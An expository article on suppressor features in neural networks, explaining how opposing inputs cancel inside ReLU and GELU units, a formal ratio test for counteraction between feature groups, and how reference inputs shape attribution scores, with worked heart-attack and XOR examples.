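# Suppressor and counteracting features in neural networks: how inputs to a unit cancel each other, and what importance scores make of it

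## How earlier features push a unit up or down

An artificial neural network is made up of units, each of which adds up numbers from earlier in the network and passes a single number on. Some of these inputs raise the sum and others lower it. An input that works against the effect of another input on the same unit is called a suppressor feature. When the inputs roughly cancel, the unit may output exactly what it would have with no input, and anyone ranking the inputs by importance can easily conclude that none of them mattered. This is a problem in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their results.

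### The arithmetic of a unit

A unit, in the sense needed here, is a single neuron, a channel of an image network (one pattern detector that the network runs over the whole picture) or a learned feature whose activation someone wants to explain. The things that feed into it are features. A feature can be a raw input value, such as a patient's symptom, or the activation of an earlier unit. Each feature xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, a number that training fixes. The unit multiplies every feature by its weight, adds the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. The result is the pre-activation:

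z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ + b

An activation function then turns z into the unit's output, which later units use as a feature. Without the activation function, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

The simplest common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones by zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A smoother alternative is the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed:

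GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution is at most z. The formula comes from keeping z with probability Φ(z), replacing it with zero otherwise, and averaging the result. A large positive z passes almost unchanged, −1 becomes about −0.16, and −3 becomes very nearly zero. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on networks that play Atari games, notes that the language models BERT and GPT use GELU.

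The bias works as a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU unit with one input and a bias of −10, whose output stays at zero until the input passes 10.

A unit for heart-attack risk will serve as the running example. It comes from Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, who call it a toy example:

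y = ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂)

The feature x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain. The feature x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a cardiac cause considerably less likely. The bias is zero. For a patient with chest pain alone, the pre-activation and output are both 0.9. For a patient with both symptoms, the pre-activation is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the output is 0.

Each feature's push is measured from a reference input, a neutral starting point. In the example, this is the patient with neither symptom, (0, 0). A feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference value. At (1, 1), chest pain contributes +0.9 and worsening pain contributes −1. The contributions add up exactly to the change in the pre-activation from its value at the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues separate them into a positive and a negative part. A contribution's sign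 depends on both the weight and the direction of the difference, so a feature with a negative weight pushes the unit up whenever its value is below the reference.

After the activation function, the two contributions no longer add up to the change in output. They sum to −0.1, but the output changes by 0. A patient with x = (0, 1) has a pre-activation of −1, and the output is still 0, so later units receive the same number for both patients. With a GELU instead of the ReLU, they would receive about −0.05 and −0.16, so some of the difference would remain.

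GELU's output can fall as the pre-activation z rises. The function has a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and rises back towards zero as z decreases further. Dejl and colleagues work through a GELU unit with a reference pre-activation of 0, upward contributions of 0.5 and downward contributions of −1.5. Together they give z = −1 and an output of −0.16. The downward contributions alone would have given z = −1.5 and a higher output of −0.10, so the upward contributions lower the output. Strictly, then, "up" and "down" refer to the pre-activation. The distinction seldom matters with ReLU, because its output never falls as z rises.

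### Why networks need downward pushes

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that removing negative weights, and with them this sort of cancellation, severely limits the functions a network can compute. If all the weights are zero or positive and the activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower an output, whatever the biases, because every step from input to output preserves order.

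This network cannot compute the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The output would have to rise from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 0), then fall back to 0 at (1, 1). But the network's output F is order-preserving, so F(0, 0) ≤ F(1, 0) ≤ F(1, 1), and it must miss at least one of the required values by 0.5 or more. Wang and colleagues show that in a network with three hidden units, reversing the sign of a single output weight is enough to make XOR possible.

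Similar results hold for spiking networks, whose units exchange timed pulses. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proves that such networks need at least two negative weights to represent every function in the class it studies. For m input spikes, only about 2·log(m) negative weights are enough to produce every possible output with a single spike.

The proof by Wang and colleagues assumes activation functions that never decrease, so it doesn't cover GELU, which decreases over part of its range. This hardly weakens the practical point, since training allows negative weights anyway.

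XOR also shows how cancellation can produce the right answer. A network can compute XOR with an "or" unit, active when at least one input is on, and an "and" unit, active when both are. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) describe this network's response to the input (1, 1). The "or" unit pushes the output up and the "and" unit pushes it down, and they cancel to give the correct output, zero.

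### Inactive, unconnected and cancelled features

Suppose the heart-attack unit had a third input, x₃, for left-handedness, with a weight of zero. Removing a feature means setting it to its reference value, here 0. The table shows what removal does in four cases.

| Feature and its situation | Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Contribution | Output before removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
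| Chest pain, inactive | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-handedness, active but without weight | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chest pain, cancelled | (1, 1, 0) | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Worsening pain, the feature that cancels it | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

An inactive feature contributes nothing to the unit's sum. Left-handedness is present in the patient but also contributes nothing, because its weight is zero. Chest pain at (1, 1) is present and has a large weight, so it adds 0.9 to the sum, but an opposing push of −1 keeps it from affecting the output. The contribution column distinguishes this cancelled feature from the other two, but the outputs don't, because removing any one of the three leaves the output unchanged.

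Removing worsening pain, however, raises the output to 0.9. The cancellation is therefore revealed by removing the feature that does the cancelling, and a search that removes only chest pain will miss it. The formal definition of counteraction builds on this asymmetry.

Hamblin and colleagues found the same contrast in a curve-detecting unit of a real image classifier, InceptionV1. Plain patches of colour barely excited or inhibited the unit. Other image crops contained one curve that excited it and another that inhibited it. When the excitation and inhibition balance, the activation alone does not indicate that the crop contains curves.

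A negative bias can have the same effect as a suppressor. In the ReLU unit with a bias of −10, an input of 8 contributes, but the output remains zero even though no other feature opposes it. Whether this counts as cancellation depends partly on convention. Dejl and colleagues leave biases out of their definitions and assume that each bias can be treated as an additional feature. Under that assumption, a negative bias can oppose the other features just as x₂ does.

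### Measuring what a feature did

An importance score, or attribution, is a number that represents how much a feature contributed to an output. For the heart-attack unit, chest pain would get one score and worsening pain another. Methods compute these scores differently, but most start from one of two operations.

The first is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. For the patient with chest pain alone, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.009, so the gradient is 0.9. For the patient with both symptoms, the same increase moves the pre-activation from −0.1 to −0.091. Because that is still below zero, the output doesn't change and the gradient is 0. This zero gradient causes the problems that many common scores have with cancelled features.

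Ablation, a cruder method, replaces a feature or a whole component of the network with a fixed or sampled value, then runs the network again to see what changes. The removals in the table are ablations. Shrikumar and colleagues list two other examples among earlier approaches, covering part of a picture and changing a single letter in a DNA sequence. They note that this takes a lot of computation, because every change requires another run of the network.

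Many methods also need a reference input to define what it means for a feature to be absent. For images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use an image of all zeros because the background is zero. The choice is less obvious for most problems, and a different reference can change which features oppose each other.

### From inhibition to conflicts between features

The idea that one signal can hold back another is much older than artificial networks. In his Nobel lecture, *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, Sherrington (1932) recalls that physiologists at first refused to believe that a nerve could stop its muscle from contracting. The Webers did not accept that the vagus nerve inhibits the heart until 1848. In 1863 Setschenov found that stimulating a frog's midbrain weakened its limb reflexes, the first experimental sign of inhibition inside the nervous system itself.

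Sherrington could not record inhibition directly and could observe it only through its effect on excitation. He therefore evoked a muscle twitch of standard size and measured how much an inhibitory stimulus reduced it. In a related test, he applied a second stimulus shortly after the first and found that a leg reflex that looked purely excitatory was a mixture of excitation and inhibition. He concluded that the two influences add algebraically at the individual neuron, as positive and negative terms do in the weighted sum of a modern unit.

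McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, included inhibition in a mathematical model of neurons that either fire or stay silent. They defined it as one group of neurons ending or preventing the activity of another group. In their basic model, one active inhibitory synapse was enough to stop a neuron from firing. They also considered relative inhibition, which only raises the threshold, so a neuron can still fire if it receives enough excitation. The heart-attack unit works this second way. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks with either kind of inhibition can realise the same logical expressions, though they may need different wiring and delays.

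Hamblin and colleagues observe that interpretability research on artificial networks has paid far more attention to what excites a unit than to what inhibits it. They connect this neglect to ReLU, which discards negative values. An image that drives a unit far below zero is therefore little help in explaining why the unit has negative weights. Those weights matter for images that would otherwise activate the unit by mistake, such as a duck's bill shown to a banana detector. Sherrington faced the same problem in studying inhibition, which is visible only when it counteracts excitation.

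Shrikumar and colleagues encountered cancellation in 2017 while developing DeepLIFT, a method that scores features by their differences from a reference. They considered a small network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, i₁ and i₂. A hidden unit computes ReLU(i₁ − i₂), and the network subtracts the result from i₁. When i₁ is 5 and i₂ is 3, the hidden unit outputs 2 and the network outputs 3. Gradient-based scores and DeepLIFT's basic rule assign all the importance to i₂ and none to i₁. They called this misleading because the scores don't reflect how i₂ cancels part of i₁ inside the hidden unit, and i₂ would have no effect on the output if i₁ were 0. They added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, but they did not define cancellation in general.

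*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring method designed around this problem. Its motivating example is a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature reading would usually lower the estimate, but a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes the reading less reassuring. The drug therefore cancels a downward push, unlike in the heart-attack unit. The later version of the work, *Hidden Conflicts*, added a general theory. Dejl and colleagues judged earlier treatments of such conflicts to be mostly anecdotal, and they replaced the informal notion of cancelling with a test that compares a unit's output before and after removing whole groups of features.

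## When one group of features counteracts another

The test that Dejl and colleagues proposed uses three outputs of the same unit: its output for the actual input, its output after removing one group of features, and its output after removing a second group as well. Let a be the actual input, f(a) the output, and C and C' the two groups. Group C counteracts group C' if

[f(a) − f(a without C)] / [f(a without C) − f(a without C and C')] < 0

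The denominator is the change that C' makes to the output when C is absent. The numerator is the further change that C makes when added to C'. A negative ratio means that the two changes have opposite signs, so C reverses at least part of the change made by C'. If either change is zero, the ratio is zero or undefined, and C does not counteract C'.

For the heart-attack unit at (1, 1), let C be worsening pain and C' chest pain. The output is 0 with both symptoms, 0.9 with chest pain alone, and 0 with neither. The ratio is (0 − 0.9) / (0.9 − 0) = −1, so worsening pain counteracts the whole effect of chest pain. If we swap the groups, all three outputs are 0 and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Chest pain does not counteract worsening pain, because worsening pain alone has no effect for chest pain to reverse.

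Two groups are in conflict if at least one of them counteracts the other. Conflict is therefore symmetric, even when only one group counteracts the other.

The ratio does not measure how large the changes are. Outputs of 0, 0.001 and 0 would also give −1. Dejl and colleagues therefore define the magnitude of a counteraction as the smaller of the two changes, ignoring their signs. The magnitude of a conflict is the larger of the magnitudes for the two directions, where a direction without counteraction counts as 0. In the example, both changes have size 0.9, so the magnitude is 0.9. If x₂ were 0.5, for pain that worsens only slightly, the output would be 0.4, the ratio (0.4 − 0.9) / 0.9 ≈ −0.56, and the magnitude 0.5.

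The definition also allows groups that contain irrelevant features. Left-handedness has no weight, so adding it to either group changes none of the outputs, and the groups still conflict. A conflict is minimal if dropping any feature or combination of features, from one or both groups, ends it. Chest pain and worsening pain form a minimal conflict because dropping either one leaves an empty group, which changes nothing and so cannot conflict with anything. A feature at its reference value never belongs to a minimal conflict, because removing it has no effect.

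### Active and inactive ReLU units

In a linear model, which is a weighted sum without an activation function, removing a group always changes the result by that group's total contribution. The ratio is the total contribution of C divided by that of C'. It is negative only if the totals have opposite signs, which requires a feature in one group that raises the result and a feature in the other that lowers it. Those two features conflict on their own, so no larger pair of groups can be minimal. The minimal conflicts in a linear model are therefore exactly the pairs of single features with opposite contributions.

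Each feature in such a pair counteracts the other. For the pre-activation of the heart-attack unit at (1, 1), the ratio is −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11 in one direction and 0.9/(−1) = −0.9 in the other. The ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, so in the unit's output the counteraction appears in only one direction.

Dejl and colleagues prove that the minimal conflicts are the same pairs in an active ReLU unit, one whose pre-activation is above zero. Removing a downward feature raises a sum that is already positive, so the output rises. Removing an upward feature next lowers the sum from a positive value, so the output falls. Because these changes have opposite signs, the downward feature counteracts the upward one. Two groups that push in the same direction cannot conflict, because the output of a ReLU never falls as its input rises. The upward feature may not counteract the downward one,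 however. With x₂ at 0.5, removing chest pain lowers the output from 0.4 to 0, and removing worsening pain afterwards leaves it at 0.

An inactive unit, with a pre-activation of zero or less, is different because its output is already as low as it can go. Removing C has to raise the output, so C must supply enough downward push to account for the whole distance below zero. Dejl and colleagues show that C counteracts C' in a minimal conflict exactly when four conditions hold:

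- C' is a single feature that pushes up.
- Every feature in C pushes down.
- The downward contributions in C add up to more than the distance of the pre-activation below zero.
- No smaller part of C meets the previous condition.

One upward feature is enough for C' because, once the sum is above zero, removing any upward feature reduces the output.

A unit with one upward contribution of 4 and downward contributions of 3, 2 and 1 has a pre-activation of −2. Removing the feature that contributes −3 brings the sum to 1, so this feature counteracts the upward one by itself. Removing only the feature that contributes −2 brings the sum to 0, and removing only the one that contributes −1 brings it to −1. Removing both brings it to 1, so they counteract the upward feature only as a pair. The unit therefore has two minimal conflicts, one with a single suppressor and one with a pair.

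"Minimal" and "smallest" thus mean different things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) draws the same distinction for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. A circuit may need all of its parts and still be larger than another circuit that could do the same task.

These results do not extend to GELU units, whose properties Dejl and colleagues leave to future work. Their paper gives the example of a GELU unit with inputs of −2 and −5. Together the inputs lower the pre-activation to −7, where the output is almost exactly 0. Without the −5 input, the output would be about −0.05, and without either it would be 0. The ratio is about −1, so the −5 input counteracts the −2 input even though both lower the pre-activation. The −2 input also counteracts the −5 input, but with a magnitude of only about 0.000001, so the sign of the ratio would mislead anyone who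 ignored the magnitude.

### Joint suppressors, XOR, saturation and veto

The table applies the definition to several small functions, with a reference of 0 for every input.

| Function and input | C | C' | f(a) | Without C | Without C and C' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − 2·x₂ − 2·x₃) at (1, 1, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| ReLU(x₁ − 2·x₂ − 2·x₃) at (1, 1, 1) | x₂, x₃ | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
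| XOR at (1, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁·(1 − x₂) at (1, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x₁·(1 − x₂) at (2, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | x₂ | x₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the function with two suppressors, either x₂ or x₃ is enough to silence x₁. The pre-activation is −3, and removing one suppressor raises it only to −1. By the definition, the pair counteracts x₁, but neither feature does so alone. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability experiments systematically miss such causes when they change one component and measure the output.

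Methods for finding circuits in language models have the same difficulty, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe an OR gate as a component that responds when any one of its inputs is present. Either x₂ or x₃ is enough to silence the unit in the table, so its silence follows this pattern. Chen and colleagues prove that removing components from an intact model cannot recover a complete OR gate, though a step-by-step search may find part of it. In the table's unit, such a search could delete x₂ and leave it out because the output doesn't change, after which x₃ would appear indispensable. If the search started with x₃, it would report x₂ instead.

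The opposite procedure starts from a run on an altered input and restores the original activations. Chen and colleagues prove that it recovers complete OR gates but can miss parts of AND gates, which need all their inputs. For the unit here, the result depends on the starting point. At (1, 0, 0) the output is 1, and restoring either suppressor lowers it to 0, so the procedure finds both. At (0, 0, 0) the output is already 0, so restoring a suppressor changes nothing.

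In XOR, the two inputs suppress each other, and the conflict has a magnitude of 1 in both directions.

The inputs to the saturating sum, min(1, x₁ + x₂), are redundant, not in conflict. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, as with joint suppressors, but the ratio is 0 because x₂ adds nothing further and does not reverse the effect of x₁.

Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes this function to show how both ablation and gradients can miss important inputs. Its hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the network subtracts the result from 1. If the bias of 1 counts as a feature, the hidden unit does contain a conflict. At (1, 1) its pre-activation is −1. Removing one input raises this only to 0, but removing both raises it to 1, so the hidden unit outputs 1. The two inputs, which are redundant for the network's output, therefore jointly suppress the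 bias inside the hidden unit.

The product x₁·(1 − x₂) is a veto, because when x₂ is 1 the output is 0 however large x₁ is. At (1, 1) it gives the same three outputs as the subtraction ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the test does not distinguish them. If x₁ is doubled, the veto still gives 0, with a ratio of −1 and a magnitude of 2, whereas the subtraction gives 1, with a ratio of −0.5 and a magnitude of 1. But a subtraction with a large weight on x₂ can still give the same results as a veto. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 10·x₂) stays at 0 for every x₁ up to 10 when x₂ is 1.

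In the retina, all motion produces excitation, including motion caused by the eye's own movements. Inhibition cancels this excitation wherever the motion coincides across the visual field, leaving a response to moving objects (recounted in Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*). The method in that paper is meant to help answer, among other questions, whether inhibitory pathways also cancel excitatory ones in artificial networks.

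### Suppression as a role

Worsening pain suppresses chest pain in the heart-attack unit at (1, 1). At (0, 1) it suppresses nothing, because there is no chest pain to counteract. In a unit for muscle strain, the same symptom might well raise the output. Whether a feature is a suppressor therefore depends on the unit, the input and the reference.

Models of the brain often assume Dale's principle, under which every neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory, so all its outgoing weights have the same sign. Ordinary artificial networks have no such restriction. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simply imposing the principle often makes training slower or less stable, but finds that it can also help recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves. A neuron that obeys the principle can still have mixed effects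 further downstream. If it inhibits another inhibitory neuron, the neurons that the second one was suppressing become more active.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found the same mixture in ResNet-50, a trained image classifier. It measured how much each position in a channel raised or lowered the target class's score. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened in later layers, where positive and negative effects became more separate.

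Liu and colleagues traced this mixing along individual paths, which are chains of connected neurons from input to output. They measured each path's contribution by multiplying the gradients along it and accumulating the product as the input moved from the reference to its actual value. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they picked out a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the output for 3. It reached the outputs through two further layers of 128 neurons each, which gave 16,384 paths to each output. Many of these paths had strong effects in opposite directions, which nearly cancelled. On the same images, the neuron had a large positive effect on the output for 9 and a large negative effect on the one for 8.

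The sign can also change over time. Liu and colleagues also studied a model of a mouse retina watching a natural movie, in which each model cell type took part in both excitatory and inhibitory paths. Some paths stayed excitatory or inhibitory throughout, but others switched during the movie. They conclude that excitation and inhibition are properties of paths, not units. This fits the definition of Dejl and colleagues, although Liu and colleagues accumulate gradients along paths, while Dejl and colleagues compare outputs after removing whole groups.

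### Conflicts across a network and inside a unit

The function f can be a whole network or a single unit. Dejl and colleagues use the term input-output conflict for cases where a model's inputs conflict in their effect on its output. In a local internal conflict, the features that feed into a particular unit conflict in their effect on that unit's activation. Either kind can occur without the other.

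XOR has an input-output conflict even when no hidden unit has a conflict between x₁ and x₂. One network that computes it has the hidden units

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the output h₁ − 2·h₂. Both inputs push both hidden units up. At (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so they contribute +2 and −2 to the output. The conflict between the inputs arises only at the output, as a local conflict between h₁ and h₂.

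The network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to compute the smaller of two inputs shows the reverse. With i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, its hidden unit, ReLU(i₁ − i₂), outputs 2. It would output 5 without i₂ and 0 without either input. The ratio is therefore (2 − 5) / (5 − 0) = −0.6, and the local conflict has magnitude 3. The whole network, however, outputs 3 with both inputs, 0 without i₂, and 0 without either. The ratio's denominator is now zero, and it is still zero if the inputs swap roles in the ratio. The network's output is nonzero only when both inputs are present, so they do not conflict at this level.

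Mueller gives a general reason for such mismatches, which is that dependence is not always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never rolled. Likewise, a feature can change a unit, and the unit can change the output, without the feature changing the output. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where many paths usually connect one component to another.

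Tracing the inputs to an individual feature recovers steps that a search targeting only the model's output misses, but it produces a longer and less selective list. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had produced a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit included a feature that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller reran the method, targeting that feature's activation instead of the model's output, and found detectors for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The search also found a feature for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test texts more than how the model continues lists.

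Under the definition, a group cannot conflict with itself at either level, because once C is removed there is nothing left to remove and the denominator is zero. Yet Liu and colleagues describe a toy network in which a feature does work against itself. The network computes a + b − a·b, and the input a affects the result both directly and through a hidden neuron that carries the product. With a = −1 and b = 2, the direct path contributes −1 and the path through the product contributes +1, so the total for a is zero. The definition can express this cancellation only as a local conflict at the output, between the direct signal and the hidden neuron.

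### The order of removal, the context and the number of groups

Counteraction sometimes runs in only one direction, as in the heart-attack unit, so anyone looking for conflicts has to try removing the groups in both orders.

All features outside the two groups stay at their actual values, and this context can determine the result. At (1, 1, 1), x₂ does not counteract x₁ in the unit with two suppressors. With x₃ at its reference value of 0, the outputs become 0, 1 and 0, and x₂ counteracts x₁ with a ratio of −1. A single test in the actual context would therefore not show that x₂ can cancel the effect of x₁ on its own.

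Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, faced the same problem with interactions. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the presence of the other. For features x₁ and x₂, the measure is

(effect of x₁ with x₂ present) − (effect of x₁ with x₂ absent)

Interaction differs from conflict. In the pre-activation of the heart-attack unit, chest pain adds 0.9 with or without worsening pain, so the interaction is zero even though the two features conflict. In the saturating sum, x₁ adds 1 when x₂ is absent and 0 when it is present, so the interaction is −1, but the features don't conflict.

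With n features, a thorough check of one pair would have to cover 2ⁿ⁻² combinations of the others. Tsang and colleagues check only two contexts, one with all the other features at their actual values and one with all of them at their reference values. They assume that higher-order interactions that require a mix of actual and reference values are unlikely. The same shortcut could be used to look for conflicts. It would expose each of the joint suppressors above, since the other suppressor is at its reference value in the second context, but it could still miss a conflict that appears only in a mixed context.

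The number of possible pairs of separate groups, C and C', grows even faster. Each feature can belong to C, to C' or to neither, which gives about 3ⁿ pairs, or roughly 3.5 billion for 20 features. Chen and colleagues also note that testing combinations of components could in theory uncover complete OR gates, but would turn the search into an NP problem, a kind for which no fast general method is known.

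A theorem on a related task suggests that shortcuts have limits. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the task of finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output of a Boolean circuit, a special case of a neural network, with a given probability. It proves that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs can come reasonably close to the smallest set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem concerns inputs that are sufficient for an output, not groups that counteract each other, so it does not settle how hard it is to find conflicts.

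The search is much easier inside a single ReLU unit, because the contributions are known. If an inactive unit has at least one feature pushing it up, adding up the downward contributions, largest first, until their total exceeds the input's distance below zero gives a smallest group that keeps it inactive. CAFE, the scoring method of Dejl and colleagues, simplifies further by comparing only two groups at each unit, everything that pushes it up and everything that pushes it down.

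## What the reference input decides

The reference input sets the values at which features count as absent, and changing it can make a suppressor and its target swap roles. For example, suppose both inputs to the heart-attack unit, ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂), now measure severity, with 0 for no symptom, 1 for a moderate one and 2 for a severe one.

| Input | Reference | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Output | Without x₁ | Without x₂ | Without both | Suppressor |
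|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | +0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | x₂ |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | −0.9 | +1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | x₁ |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | +0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | none |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +0.9 | +1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The first three rows describe the same patient and the same unit. When the reference input is a patient with no symptoms, worsening pain (x₂) suppresses chest pain (x₁). With (0, 1) as the reference, worsening pain is already at its reference value, so it cannot belong to any minimal conflict, and the conflict disappears.

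The roles reverse when the reference is (2, 2), a patient with two severe symptoms. Chest pain contributes 0.9·(1 − 2) = −0.9, and worsening pain contributes −1·(1 − 2) = +1. Removing chest pain now means raising it to 2, which gives an output of 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Removing worsening pain as well gives a pre-activation of 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 and an output of 0. The ratio is (0 − 0.8) / (0.8 − 0) = −1, so x₁ counteracts x₂ with magnitude 0.8. This patient's pain worsens less than the severe patient's, which points towards a heart attack, but the milder chest pain cancels that effect.

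The conditions for an inactive ReLU unit determine which input, if either, suppresses the other for every reference (r₁, r₂). At (1, 1), x₂ suppresses x₁ whenever r₁ is below 1 and r₂ is below 0.9, and x₁ suppresses x₂ whenever r₂ is above 1 and r₁ is above about 1.11. No other reference produces a conflict. The original result therefore holds for any reference with sufficiently mild symptoms, not just zero.

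The last two rows describe a patient whose chest pain does not worsen with breathing. With (0, 0) as the reference, chest pain accounts for the whole output. With (0, 1) as the reference, the missing suppressor contributes −1·(0 − 1) = +1, so its absence is credited with raising the output. Both differences from this second reference are necessary, since undoing either one returns the output to 0.

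### Features that match the reference

Dejl and colleagues use the term missingness for the requirement that a feature equal to its reference value get a score of zero. They adapted this requirement from earlier work on the scoring method SHAP. Any score that multiplies a feature's difference from the reference by some factor meets it. The requirement is sensible for explaining a change, because a feature that stayed the same cannot have caused the change.

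A reference value is usually also a value that real inputs can take. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the same number then stands for both a missing feature and a real one that happens to have that value. With a black reference image, for example, a black pixel can get no credit even if it belongs to the object the network recognised.

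*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) notes that a constant reference also tends to underrate features close to it and overrate features far from it. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) give examples from integrated gradients, a score that adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. With a black reference and altered brightness or saturation, the method failed to pick out dark parts of objects, such as a boat's hull.

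When a suppressor's score is lost, the score of the input it counteracts also becomes harder to interpret. In the second row of the table, chest pain still contributes +0.9, but no other score explains why the unit stays inactive.

### Zeros, averages and samples

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they therefore use a blank background. Some scores have an implicit reference. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for instance, amounts to using a reference of zeros.

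Zero is less natural elsewhere. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, a 2021 paper on tabular data, gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are names of categories. Zero is then one of the categories and does not mean that the feature is missing. For a measurement such as blood pressure, zero is a value that no living patient has. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a path from zero to the input may start in a region without training data, where training does not constrain the network's gradients.

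The mean stays closer to the data, but it need not resemble any real case. The mean of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, is a uniform grey picture. If half of all patients had moderate chest pain, a fifth had moderate worsening pain and the rest had neither symptom, the mean reference would be (0.5, 0.2). At (1, 1), worsening pain would still suppress chest pain, but with a magnitude of 0.45 instead of 0.9. A median avoids fractional symptoms, but on a ward where most patients have moderate chest pain, the median of x₁ is 1, so chest pain cannot get any credit in a typical patient. When analysts standardise their data by subtracting each feature's mean, zero and the mean are the same reference.

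Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results for DNA with a reference made of the background frequencies of the four letters. Networks commonly receive each position as four numbers, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. If A has a background frequency of 0.3, the number for A differs from the reference by +0.7 where A is present and by −0.3 where it is absent. An absent letter can therefore push the output up or down, which it could not do if the reference were all zeros.

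Shrikumar and colleagues also shuffled each DNA sequence several times, scored the original against each shuffled version and averaged the results. Shuffling keeps the letters but breaks up their order, so it suits questions about patterns. A shuffle can leave a letter in place by chance, and that letter then scores zero in that comparison, a problem that averaging reduces.

Sampling references from the data works in a similar way. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) recommends it for cases such as brain activity, which is rarely flat even at rest. But averaging signed contributions can hide a conflict. For the patient at (1, 1), chest pain contributes +0.9 with the reference (0, 0) and −0.9 with (2, 2), while worsening pain contributes −1 and +1. Both averages are zero, although each reference reveals a conflict of magnitude 0.8 or more. Anyone looking for suppressors should therefore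 test for conflict against each reference before averaging.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes that the reference be a neutral input on the decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided between classes. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. The closest equivalent in the heart-attack unit is the line where the pre-activation is zero, and both (0, 0) and (2, 1.8) lie on it. x₂ suppresses x₁ when the reference is (0, 0), but x₁ suppresses x₂ when the reference is (2, 1.8).

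### Zero in a network without biases

Dejl and colleagues consider a reference input of zeros slightly more principled than one of means or medians for CAFE, their scoring method. Their reasons depend on how they compute reference values for hidden units. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, uses a hidden unit's activation on the reference input as its reference value. Dejl and colleagues instead run the reference input through a copy of the network with every bias set to zero.

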